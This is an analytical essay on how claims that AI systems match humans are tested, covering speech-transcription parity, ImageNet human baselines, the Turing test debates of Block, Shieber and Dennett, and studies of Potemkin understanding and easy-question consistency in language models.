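The one clear exception was that Microsoft's system tended to confuse hesitations ("uh") with acknowledgements ("uh-huh"), which people seldom did. The two sound alike, but speakers say "uh" to keep their turn, while listeners say "uh-huh" to let the other person continue. Anyone following the conversation usually knows which to expect. The word error rate counts this mistake the same as writing "a" for "the".

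Human and machine error rates were also highly correlated across speakers, so people who were hard for the transcribers were usually hard for the software too. This is looser agreement than error consistency, which compares answers item by item, because two listeners can both struggle with a speaker who mumbles and still get different words wrong.

Stolcke and Droppo also ran an informal game that asked people to tell the software's faulty transcripts from the vendor's. The players were right 188 times out of 353, or 53%, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.1% to 58.5%. That is consistent with guessing, but the interval is too wide to establish that their accuracy was within five percentage points of 50%.

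The players saw only utterances that contained errors, which hid any difference in how often each source made them. Software that made twice as many mistakes as the vendor could still have passed if each mistake looked human. The players also had no audio, so they couldn't hear whether a speaker had mumbled the mistranscribed word or said it clearly. And since the human errors came from the vendor, the result doesn't cover IBM's more careful transcribers. The game supports only the claim that a mistake by Microsoft's system looked much like a mistake by a commercial transcriber when people saw it in writing.

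### Speech that the test left out

Microsoft's 2017 announcement listed several remaining problems: distant microphones in noisy rooms, accents, languages with little training data, and understanding what a speaker means. Accents still cause errors. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) tested a leading open-source system on recordings of 13 men with non-standard British accents. About 10% of the transcripts consisted of errors, close to the rate at which Microsoft had claimed parity on CallHome. Most of the substitutions changed the meaning, and they often affected verbs or names.

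An average error rate can also hide which speakers the errors affect. Earlier research had pointed to racial disparities in how well these systems handle African American Vernacular English. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021) studied the effects on African American users in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* and found that the failures caused psychological harm, such as making people feel "othered", as well as inconvenience.

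Some newer systems also write fluent sentences that nobody spoke. One is Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022. In *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024), 4 of 16 transcripts of whole conversations contained an invented sentence. In one conversation, a woman described her mother's death, and Whisper added "My wife, whom I loved so much". If that conversation had 2,000 words, a ten-word invented sentence would raise the word error rate by only half a percentage point.

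*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) summarises a study in which Koenecke and colleagues (2024) ran Whisper on more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of these inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence. Whisper invented more text for speakers who paused longer, and long pauses are a symptom of aphasia. According to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), Barański and colleagues found that one version of Whisper produced text for 40.3% of recordings without any speech. The word error rate is undefined for these recordings because N, the number of words in the correct transcript, is zero.

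Recent direct comparisons with people give mixed results. *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) reports an error rate of 5.14% for an automatic system, measured against human transcripts of 599 clips from American stations. When a second person transcribed 100 of the clips, the two human versions differed by 2.57%. The paper describes this gap as modest, but the software disagreed with a person about twice as often as another person did. (The ratio is only rough, because the two figures come from different numbers of clips.)

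In *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025), people and software transcribed New Jersey licence plate numbers from damaged radio audio. People did better than Google's recogniser at every level of damage. But for one audio encoding method, a recogniser based on Whisper did better than people when the bursts of errors were short. So whether software matched people in 2025 and 2026 still depended on the recording and the software, and systems newer than Whisper may do better.

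### A human score from one annotator

The best-known human baseline in image recognition came mainly from one person. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, from dog breeds to household objects. In its early contests, a system could give five labels for each photograph, and its answer counted as wrong only if all five labels were wrong. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports that one annotator labelled 1,500 images under this rule and had an error rate of 5.1%. A second annotator labelled 258 images and had an error rate of 12.0%. The winning system of 2014 had an error rate of 6.7% on the full test set, worse than the first annotator's but much better than the second's.

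The following year Microsoft announced that a system with an error rate of 4.94% had surpassed people. The first annotator's score was based on 1,500 images, so sampling error alone gives it a 95% confidence interval of about 4.0% to 6.2%. The comparison therefore couldn't show that the system was better than this one person, let alone people in general.

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) measured human accuracy again in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, this time with people who had prepared much more. Five people practised for about two months with a 400-page guide to the categories, then spent four weeks labelling 2,000 images. Half came from ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2, a newer set collected in nearly the same way. Each person gave one label per image, and any label that fitted something in the picture counted as correct.

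On the original images, the five people scored between 91.9% and 97.3%. They were 3 to 9 percentage points ahead of the models of early 2015, when the first claims of superhuman accuracy appeared. By 2020 the best model scored 95.5%, which Shankar and colleagues treated as level with the best person's score. On the newer images, however, the model's score fell to 89.6%, while no person's score changed by more than one percentage point.

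The remaining human errors were mostly on animals, especially dog breeds. On the 590 categories of inanimate objects, the best person scored above 99% on both sets of images, while the best model scored 95% on the original set and 89% on the new one. The overall scores were similar in 2020 partly because the models' accuracy on dogs made up for their mistakes on objects. A single average does not show this, so Shankar and colleagues recommend separate scores for dogs, other animals and objects.

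The five people in this baseline were all co-authors of the study, because few others would have put in the time. Three of them had also helped decide which labels counted as correct. These three didn't look at the images for six months before training began, and the other two came first and third on the original images, so memory probably didn't matter much. But all five took part in a final review of the labels. The result describes a few highly motivated ImageNet specialists, and an ordinary person would do worse on the same task.

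The answer key can also affect the comparison. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the standard test images and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and a third of the images had more than one correct label. With the new labels, which accept any valid answer, accuracy rose by at most 1.2% for models trained in the traditional way on labelled photographs and by 5–6% for general-purpose models that handle both text and images. One plausible explanation is that the traditional models had learned patterns in the old labels. A person who correctly named an object in a mislabelled photograph would also have been marked wrong under the old labels.

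Careful human labels can be wrong too. Volkov and colleagues describe an earlier study of difficult images on which OpenAI's GPT-4o and trained annotators gave different answers. When the annotators looked again, about half the time they either accepted the model's answer or added it to their own.

### Unequal conditions

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies a distinction from linguistics to this problem. Competence is what someone knows, and performance is what they do on a particular occasion. A native speaker who accidentally says "swimmed" still knows the past tense of "swim". Babies drop toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface, which suggests they expect unsupported things to fall. The distinction also fits the CallHome transcribers, since Microsoft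 measured how professionals performed on an ordinary job and IBM came closer to measuring what they were able to do.

Unequal test conditions can make either the model or the people look better. Programs that beat people at video games have sometimes had a constant view of the entire map and reactions faster than any human's. Image classifiers have looked stranger than they are because they have to choose from a fixed list of labels. Some confidently label a pattern of noise as a "crossword puzzle", which no person would do unprompted. When researchers gave people the same restriction, people's choices agreed with the classifiers' more often than chance would predict.

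Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons fairer:

- Give the machine human limits. Tiny changes to a photograph of a cat can make a network classify it as a dog. When researchers passed the images through a model of the human retina first, the changes needed to fool the network were large enough that people who glimpsed the picture also took it for a dog.
- Give people the machine's limits, as in the experiment with the noise patterns.
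- Adapt the task to each side. People can recognise an object in a small patch of a photograph until the patch shrinks past a certain point, and then their accuracy collapses. Networks seemed to decline gradually, but only on patches chosen to suit people. On patches chosen to suit networks, their accuracy collapsed too.

If a difference between people and a model remains after such adjustments, it is stronger evidence that their competence really differs. For example, convolutional networks of that period stayed near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, and Firestone could find no unfairness in the test that would explain it. The same reasoning applies when a model matches people. If it does as well as people who saw only isolated fragments of a conversation, an obvious next test is to show those people the whole conversation.

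Critics of AI can also set the human standard too high. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", comparing machines with an idealised picture of human ability. The second ImageNet annotator got about one in eight photographs wrong, which would have surprised anyone who assumed that people label photographs almost perfectly. Measuring human performance protects against both mistakes, provided that readers can find out how it was measured.

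### Who belongs in the baseline?

Readers often can't find out which people a model matches. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 reports on tests of models that work with images and text. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for the people tested. For the other 48, readers can't tell whether people had ten seconds per question or unlimited time.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard for tests of whether models have dangerous knowledge of chemistry and biology. Drawing on Wei and colleagues (2025), they observe that developers may claim scores "above human average" without defining how expert the humans were. The standard asks developers to state who the people were, how they scored, how their test differed from the model's, and how the developers recruited them and got them to perform. A developer with no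 human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 against the whole standard. All three included some of the recommended details, but inconsistently, and a few details appeared in none of them.

STREAM covers the quality of the reporting, not the test, so a developer could satisfy it by accurately describing a poor baseline. Even that would be useful. Xiong and colleagues' parity claim was easy to challenge partly because they described their vendor's procedure in enough detail for others to see how IBM's differed, and submitted the human transcripts for release to other researchers.

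In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) propose comparing AI systems with a standard group of people, a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. These people would get the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI system. The system's score on each of ten cognitive faculties, such as memory, reasoning and attention, would be the percentage of the sample that it beats.

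This would prevent developers from picking a convenient group, and it suits claims about how a system compares with adults in general. It is less suitable for claims about professional work, because a representative sample of 1,000 adults might include only four doctors. A system could beat 99% of that sample on medical questions and still do worse than every doctor in it. Burnell and colleagues say that such tests can't replace trials of a system in its intended job.

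Burnell and colleagues describe a system that scores above the median on all ten faculties as matching the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample, but the half it beats may differ from one faculty to the next. If two abilities were unrelated, only a quarter of people would be below the median on both. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the true share would be higher, but it would shrink as more faculties were added. If a system scored just above all ten medians, most of the sample would therefore still beat it on at least one faculty.

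## Can a system pass without the ability being tested?

A model that matches the right comparison group of people may still have produced its answers in a way that needs little of the ability being tested. Philosophers have mostly argued about this possibility in connection with the Turing test, where the ability is intelligence, meaning the ability to think or reason at all. They disagree partly because some ask whether passing proves that a system is intelligent, while others ask only whether it makes this very likely.

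### Why Turing chose text

Alan Turing, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), had the players type their messages in order to separate intellectual abilities from physical ones. He saw little point in making a thinking machine seem more human by dressing it up in artificial flesh. The channel was narrow, but the interrogator could ask about almost anything. In Turing's sample questions, the interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, the sum of two five-digit numbers and a chess move. (The witness takes about 30 seconds over the sum and gets it wrong by 100. Turing later explains that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate mistakes, because perfect arithmetic would give it away.)

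The interrogator can also follow up on an answer. Turing compares the game to an oral exam, which examiners use to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, the witness has written a sonnet that compares someone to a summer's day, and the interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well. The witness replies that it wouldn't scan. The interrogator then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the witness objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the interrogator points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the witness replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one.

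A student who had memorised a commentary on the poem might manage the first of these answers but would probably struggle by the third. The Spanish medical exam also has a narrow output channel, but its questions are all fixed in advance, so none depends on how a candidate answered the one before.

### A machine that looks up its replies

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that could pass any test of this kind without thinking. People can type only a finite number of conversations in an hour. Block imagines a huge team of programmers who list every conversation in which the second speaker's replies make sense, perhaps by writing what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. Each time the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with everything typed so far, picks one at random and types its next line. It repeats this until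 the hour is up.

The machine would respond sensibly to whatever the interrogator typed, yet in Block's view it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of all the replies. Block compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but they aren't evidence of how well he plays. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it, so no amount of behaviour can prove that a system is intelligent. He would still accept that Martians could be intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently from ours, and rules out only certain methods, such as retrieving stored replies.

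The example matters less for claims about capability. A complete table could hold an hour's conversation on any subject, so someone who wanted only that would lose nothing by using it. The table is a problem for someone who takes the conversation as evidence of something further, such as the ability to think or to continue into a second hour.

### How big the table would have to be

One objection is that nobody could build such a machine. Suppose an interrogator types 100 words and has ten sensible choices for each. There are then 10^100 possible inputs, and the table must contain a reply to each. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so even if every atom could store one conversation, the table would cover only one in 10^20 of those required. Block's own estimate for an hour-long test is 10^1500.

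Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly, and one conceivable exception refutes a definition. But Turing may not have been offering a definition. The philosophers Copeland and Proudfoot, quoted in McDermott's (2013) *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, argue that Turing needed only to claim that any machine in the actual world that does well in the game thinks. A table that cannot physically exist does not refute that claim. It also gives an evaluator no reason to doubt a real system, because the probability that the system contains such a table is effectively zero.

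Memorising the answers to a fixed exam takes far less storage than memorising replies for a long, unrestricted conversation. The answer key to 100 four-option questions fits in 25 bytes. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, enough for 80 billion such keys. If the examiner shuffles the questions, the system must also store enough of each question to recognise it, but this adds little. Memorised answers therefore can't explain success in a long, unrestricted conversation, but they could easily explain a perfect score on a published exam, although it takes evidence to show whether they do in a particular case.

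The size argument rules out a complete table, but not methods that need far less storage. Block suggests combining a modest number of stored conversations with tricks like ELIZA's. Such a program would only have to do as well as ordinary people, who misread questions, get bored and ramble. PARRY didn't need an enormous table because its judges could do so little to expose it.

McDermott complains that many people wrongly conclude from Block that clever programmers will always have tricks for faking intelligence. The possibility in principle of an impossibly large table is no evidence that small tricks would work. That evidence has to come from actual programs that passed, and these show only that tricks work under the conditions of those tests. McDermott also points out that even the complete table needs a fixed time limit and judges who don't compare their conversations. If it stores a single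 reply to each message, two judges who type the same thing will get the same reply.

McDermott's main argument is that the table might be intelligent. Suppose scientists wrote a program that modelled a human mind and worked out each reply as a person would. They could run it on every possible series of messages and store its replies in a table. The table would be the program with all its work done in advance, much as a programmer might store a list of square roots instead of calculating each one when needed. McDermott argues that anyone who would attribute mental states to the program should also attribute them to the table, which would have "the same intelligence, just a shorter lifespan".

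Block would probably not accept this. He holds that even a table that came into existence by cosmic accident would be unintelligent, because the processing that produces its replies is too simple. The disagreement is about whether a system has to do its thinking at the time it answers, and no transcript could settle that. McDermott needs only to show that we can't assume the table is unintelligent, and he seems to be right about that. But his argument doesn't apply to a 25-byte answer key, which is far too small to contain a doctor's knowledge worked out in advance.

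### What the judge gains by choosing the questions

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) uses interactive proofs, an idea from computer science, to explain why a sample of conversation can tell us about conversations that never took place. In an interactive proof, a "prover" convinces a "verifier" of something by responding to challenges the prover couldn't have predicted.

For example, suppose a prover claims that two large networks of dots and lines are different, meaning that no rearrangement of the dots would turn one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one of the networks, shuffles its dots and asks the prover which one it was. A capable prover can always tell if the networks are different, but has to guess if they are the same, because the shuffled version then contains no clue. The chance of guessing correctly k times in a row is 1/2^k, which is less than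 one in a million after 20 rounds. The verifier never gets an ordinary proof, but can make the risk of error as small as they like with more rounds.

Shieber applies the same reasoning to conversation. Say that a system has a general ability to converse if it would respond sensibly in more than half of all possible conversations. A judge tries k of these, chosen at random, and passes the system if it responds sensibly in more than 75% of them. The probability that a system without the general ability passes is then less than

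e^(−k/16),

which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000.

Testing a system on long conversations can rule out memorisation. A system that memorises replies to a fixed list of questions needs storage in proportion to the length of the list. But the number of possible conversations grows exponentially with their length, so in the earlier example each extra word would make the table of replies ten times bigger. A system that does well on a random sample of long enough conversations must therefore either have an impossibly large memory or be doing something other than retrieving memorised replies.

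To exclude the first option, Shieber has to assume a limit on how much information the universe can hold. He allows one bit for every cube with sides of 10^−35 metres, a scale below which physicists don't expect storage to be possible. This gives 10^184 bits for the accessible universe, which he rounds up to 10^200. English text carries about one bit per character, so the number of possible texts passes 10^200 at around 670 characters, or 140 words. Less than a minute of conversation would therefore expose a machine that relied on a table. Even if the universe could hold 10^1000 times as much, about 800 words would be enough.

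This assumption is extremely safe, but it is about physics, so Block's point about logical possibility still holds, as Shieber accepts. He claims only to have answered Block's argument, not to have shown that anything that passes is intelligent. Block also mentions machines that the size limit doesn't exclude, such as a computer that works out what a person would type by simulating every particle in their body. This computer could answer any question the person could, but Block thinks it arguably wouldn't be thinking.

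The assumption that the judge samples from all possible conversations is much less likely to hold in practice than the one about physics. The calculation supports a conclusion only about the kinds of conversation the judge might have chosen. In Jones and Bergen's games, most interrogators made small talk, so the results are good evidence that the winning models can make small talk with strangers and weaker evidence about anything else. A skilled judge can do better than random sampling by following up on weaknesses in earlier replies, while a judge who asks only what most people ask will do worse.

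Shieber also describes the "cooked demo", in which the questioner sticks to topics that the program handles well. Someone who reads the transcript afterwards can't tell that this happened, and has to trust that the questioner chose the questions freely and that the program's makers didn't know them in advance. A published exam clearly fails the second condition, because its questions are already public.

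The judge must also know that the system is working alone. Shieber gives a six-line program that takes two Turing tests at once by sending each judge's messages to the other, so both judges receive replies written by a human.

### Quick probes and cheapened tests

Dennett (2004), in *Can Machines Think?*, first published in 1985, defends the unrestricted Turing test as a quick probe, a small test that hardly anything without the real ability could pass. He compares it to a test for great cities, which a city passes if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat a particular French fish dish for lunch. None of these things makes a city great, but a place that offers all of them on an ordinary day almost certainly has much else to offer.

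This is an argument about probability. A small town could pass by hiring some musicians, a few athletes and a cook, and borrowing one painting. The test still works because towns have no reason to do this, so hardly any place that isn't a great city passes, and the likelihood ratio is high. In *Turing's Brainchild*, his later introduction to Turing's paper, Dennett compares Turing's test to the net on a basketball hoop, which makes it easy to see whether the ball went through. Scoring doesn't consist in moving the net, and in the same way a pass can be good evidence of thinking without being what thinking is. Block's table therefore doesn't undermine the test when people use it as evidence.

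How much a quick probe shows depends on the range of things it might check. If the city inspector announces that she will look only for a Rembrandt, a town can pass by borrowing one from a museum. *Turing Tests* (Firschein, 1986) summarises Dennett as concluding that the unrestricted test is "plenty strong if well used" and that "cheapened versions" of it are everywhere. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, PC Therapist fooled half of its judges in 1991, and Eugene Goostman fooled a third in 2014. Both trials were very small, so they gave little reason to expect the programs to do as well against interrogators in general.

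Demanding probes can have the opposite problem. French (2000), in *Peeking behind the screen*, argues that no computer could pass a rigorous Turing test unless it had experienced the world as people do. Interrogators could expose it with questions that draw on associations people build up over a lifetime, such as how well an invented word would work as the name of a breakfast cereal. French believes such questions could even reveal physical differences between the candidates, although Turing chose text to hide them. But a system that failed because it hadn't lived a human life could still be intelligent. A pass is also harder to interpret now than it was in 2000, because language models learn from people's writing and may pick up many of these associations without having the experiences.

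### Systems built to pass

AI developers have strong reasons to want their models to do well on famous tests, whereas towns have little reason to fake greatness. A pass is weaker evidence of the ability when the developer built the system to pass, even if nobody cheated.

Suppose 90% of systems with some ability pass a test, compared with 2% of systems without it. The likelihood ratio is 45, so a pass raises a 50% probability that a system has the ability to about 98%. Now suppose each developer makes 100 versions of a system, tries them all on the test and releases one that passed. If none of a developer's versions has the ability and their results are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. A developer whose versions all have the ability is almost certain to get at least one pass. The ratio falls to about 1.15, so a pass raises the probability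 from 50% to only 54%. The released version's score may be the same in both cases. Trying that version on fresh questions of the same difficulty would restore most of the lost evidence, because luck on the first test wouldn't carry over.

Developers can also adjust a single model repeatedly until it does well, and language models are a special case of this. In their basic training, they predict the next piece of a text, usually one that a person wrote, and the training procedure adjusts them to make the real continuation more probable. The procedure therefore comes close to rewarding resemblance to human writing. If a program designed to plan delivery routes could hold a convincing conversation, that would be much more surprising and much better evidence of general intelligence.

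The same applies to exams. Training data can include textbooks, practice questions and worked answers, and developers may train a model further on questions like those on the exam. Human candidates prepare too, but they can't read nearly as much. The evidence linking exam results to later performance comes from people who prepared in the usual human ways.

A system prepared for a test may still have the ability being tested. Driving instructors prepare their pupils for a driving test, and most who pass can drive. Preparation weakens the evidence when there is an easier way to pass than acquiring the ability, as there clearly is for a fixed exam. For long, unplanned questioning by a competent judge, the easiest way to pass may be to learn much of the subject. Predicting what a doctor will write about an unfamiliar case, for example, may require much of the doctor's knowledge. Knowing that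 a system was built to pass should therefore greatly weaken the evidence from a published multiple-choice exam, but weaken the evidence from a demanding conversation much less.

*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) argues that Turing excluded machines built specifically to pass his test. Turing wanted a machine that learned, and expected it to pick up human-like mistakes as it did. In a 1951 lecture, he said that arranging a machine's experiences so that it automatically developed a structure chosen in advance would be "a gross form of cheating". On this reading, ELIZA and the scripted chatbots that later won prizes never qualified for Turing's test, so their successes don't count against it. Turing's 1950 paper is less clear, because it describes a machine "programmed for playing the game" that makes deliberate arithmetic mistakes.

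Today's language models come closer to what Turing had in mind than scripted programs do, because they learn from examples, and Gonçalves accepts that they pass. But some of their success depends on how they are prompted. GPT-4.5 did far better in Jones and Bergen's games when told to adopt a persona, which presumably didn't make it more intelligent.

Gonçalves thinks the achievement still showed that a machine can master language by learning from patterns of use, without handwritten rules. Gonçalves asks who, before this happened, "would have claimed that language learning and use require no intelligence". The question is aimed at the AI effect, the habit of deciding, once a machine can do a task, that the task never needed intelligence. Turing made a similar observation in 1948, when he wrote that people are less inclined to see intelligence in a machine once they can explain its behaviour.

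Critics can fall into the same habit if they discount every pass because of how developers trained the system. They can avoid this by naming the shortcut they suspect and predicting where it would fail. For example, someone who thinks a model has memorised the letters in an answer key should expect its score to fall sharply when the examiner reorders the options.

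## Do exam questions written for people work on a model?

Good examiners write questions to catch the mistakes people make. Some children think a longer decimal is always bigger, so a teacher can find them by asking whether 0.35 is more than 0.4, but not whether 0.35 is more than 0.2, which they would get right anyway. A model may have misunderstandings that no child has, and questions written to catch human ones could miss them. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this worry and tests seven models for such misunderstandings.

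### How one question can stand in for a concept

The framework treats a concept as a rule for sorting examples. For the haiku, a poem of three lines with 5, 7 and 5 syllables, let X be the set of all relevant texts, including poems and proposed definitions. An interpretation is a function f that gives each text in X a 1 if it counts as valid and a 0 if it doesn't. Understanding haiku means having the one correct interpretation, written f*.

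Nobody can check a person's verdict on every possible poem, but a few questions are usually enough because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who believes that the middle line has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. Let F_h be the set of interpretations that people might have, including the correct one, f*. A keystone set is a minimal set of questions for which f* is the only interpretation in F_h that gives all the correct answers.

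In the invented example below, three interpretations come from people and the fourth from a model that accepts the right definition but fails to detect an extra syllable.

| Is this valid? | Correct interpretation | "The middle line has eight syllables" | "It must also be about nature" | Model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A. The definition "three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables" | Yes | No | No | Yes |
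| B. A 5-7-5 poem about snow | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| C. A 5-8-5 poem about snow | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| D. A 5-7-5 poem about a traffic jam | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Question A is a keystone by itself, because only the correct human interpretation accepts the definition as it stands. D is also a keystone by itself, but B isn't, because the person who thinks a haiku must be about nature also gets it right. If these are the only ways people think about haiku, an examiner can skip the other three questions once a person answers A correctly. The model also answers A correctly, but it then wrongly accepts the poem in C. When a system passes the keystone but gives a wrong answer about the same concept, Mancoridis and colleagues call that answer a potemkin, after the fake villages of that name.

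F_l is the set of interpretations that language models might have. The paper's formal result is that keystones are valid tests for models if F_l = F_h. According to its abstract, exams are valid *only* if models misunderstand concepts as people do, but this stronger claim doesn't follow. A model that answered "no" to everything would be unlike any of the three people in the table, but it would still fail question A. The exam is valid for a model as long as no interpretation the model might have agrees with f* on the whole keystone set but differs from it elsewhere.

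That condition is weaker, and examiners can sometimes meet it by adding a question. In the table, A and C together are enough, since only the correct interpretation leads to right answers on both. The model still misunderstands haiku in a way that no person does, but it no longer passes. García-Hidalgo and colleagues found that the questions that were hard for models on the Spanish exams differed from those that were hard for people. Such evidence is a reason to suspect that an exam doesn't work on models, but establishing that requires finding potemkins.

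### Correct definitions, wrong uses

Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as their keystones. They asked the seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The researchers marked the 224 definitions themselves and judged 94.2% correct.

They then tested whether the models could use the concepts they had defined correctly, with three kinds of task:

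- Classifying: deciding whether an example is a true instance of the concept. For the literary and game-theory concepts there were ten examples each, half of them genuine. For the biases, the models read 40 Reddit posts by people asking whether they were overreacting, and psychologists supplied the answer key.
- Generating: producing an example that also meets some extra requirements, such as being about friendship, using dialogue and including the word "gravity".
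- Editing: changing an example so that it becomes an instance of the concept or stops being one, for instance by filling a gap in a haiku.

| Task | Reported potemkin rate | Answers that were wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifying | 0.55 | about 27.5% |
| Generating | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% |

The reported error rates are not all on the same scale. A model that guesses on a yes-or-no question is wrong half the time, so the researchers doubled the classification error to make guessing score 1. They did not scale the error rates for generating and editing, because guessing does not produce a valid sonnet half the time. Halving all three figures to undo the scaling would therefore give 20% for generating and editing, which is half the true error rate.

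Classifying therefore looks like the worst task in the paper's figures, even though it had the fewest wrong answers. It had the fewest partly because a model can get a yes-or-no question right by luck. The models also varied a good deal. On generating, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 23% of the time and Qwen2-VL failed 62%.

In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o correctly explained an alternating rhyme scheme (ABAB), then completed a poem in that scheme with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word didn't rhyme. A person who misunderstood the scheme would presumably have said that the word fit.

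The models may have had a consistent but mistaken idea of each concept, or no consistent idea at all. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to produce an instance or a non-instance of a concept, then showed each model its own output in a separate query and asked whether it was an instance. They doubled these scores too. Without the doubling, models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases overall, ranging from 1.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o.

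A model that contradicts itself doesn't fit the framework well. An interpretation is a function, so it always gives the same text the same verdict. If a model accepts a poem one day and rejects it the next, there is no single f for an examiner to discover, and a correct answer to a keystone question shows only that the model answered correctly that time.

The researchers also devised an automatic test that needs no hand-labelled examples. When a model got a standard benchmark question right, they had it write five related questions, answer them and grade each answer in a fresh query. They also had it write slightly wrong answers and grade those, to catch models that mark every answer correct. The grades were wrong 31% of the time (0.62 after doubling). The paper presents this as a lower bound on potemkins, because a model may also overlook its own mistakes. But it is a lower bound on misunderstanding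 only if every wrong grade comes from misunderstanding, and some may come from arithmetic slips or from questions the model wrote badly.

### Would people have done better?

The experiment had no human comparison group. Mancoridis and colleagues considered whether their tasks were too hard, and gave examples of failures that they thought nobody who understood the concept would make. The ABAB poem is a convincing example. But the main result is a failure rate, and a few examples don't show how often people who can define these concepts would fail the same tasks.

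Some of the tasks look hard for anyone. One asked for a three-by-three table of payoffs in which every number was different and an exact number of outcomes were Pareto optimal, meaning that no player could do better without another doing worse. An economist could understand the idea and still get the table wrong at first. For the Reddit posts, the answer counted as correct was the majority vote of three psychologists, but whether a worried stranger is "catastrophizing" is partly a matter of opinion.

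The keystones have a similar problem. The paper assumes that a person who can clearly define a concept understands it. Teachers know that this is often false, because many students can recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium without being able to find one. If people can define a concept correctly and still misjudge examples of it, then F_h contains interpretations like the model's in the haiku table. In that case, a definition is not a keystone even for people, and a model that defines a concept but misapplies it is making a mistake that people also make.

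Mancoridis and colleagues partly addressed this by simulating larger keystones. They required a model to define a concept and classify several examples correctly, then checked whether it could answer ten more questions about the concept. Larger keystones improved the results only modestly. But the test is demanding if all ten answers have to be right. A model that answered each question correctly 95% of the time, independently, would get all ten right for only 60% of concepts.

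A model may also fail because it lacks some other skill that the task needs. To recognise a haiku you have to count syllables, and someone who counts "fire" as two syllables instead of one has not misunderstood haiku. In Firestone's terms, the mistake is in performance, not competence. Language models of this period were often bad at tasks involving the sounds and letters of words. That could explain some of the failures on rhyme and metre, but hardly those on game theory.

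The experiment shows that these models often failed to use concepts they had defined correctly. It doesn't show whether a correct definition made correct use any more likely. Testing that would require comparing how well the models used concepts they had defined correctly with how well they used those they had defined wrongly, but only 13 of the 224 definitions were wrong. The most useful missing number is still the failure rate on the generating tasks for people who gave correct definitions. If it were 5%, the models' 40% would be strong evidence that the exam doesn't work for models as it does for people, but if it were 35%, there would be hardly any evidence of that.

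### Easy questions, sixteen times

All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, and much better ones have replaced them. In *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind tested 18 newer models on deliberately easy questions. The name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known set of very hard questions for experts.

Humanity's First Exam has 544 prompts, arranged in 136 families of four. In one prompt, the model has to give the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign. In another, it has to count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Each family has one original question and three variants that change its wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. A model gets credit for a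 family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on each of four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers.

The five best models answered 96–98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. Under the stricter rule, they got credit for 85.8% of families on average (range 80.5–92.4%). The weakest of the 18 models got credit for 18.6%.

The drop is smaller than it would be if errors fell at random. A model that was right 97% of the time, independently on each attempt, would get 16 answers in a row right with probability

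0.97^16 ≈ 0.61,

so it would get credit for about 61% of families. The top five did much better than that, which means that their errors were concentrated in a minority of families. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which came first, answered 97.8% of prompts correctly and got credit for 92.4% of families. Roughly speaking, its errors (2.2% of answers) all fell in the remaining 7.6% of families, where it was wrong about 29% of the time.

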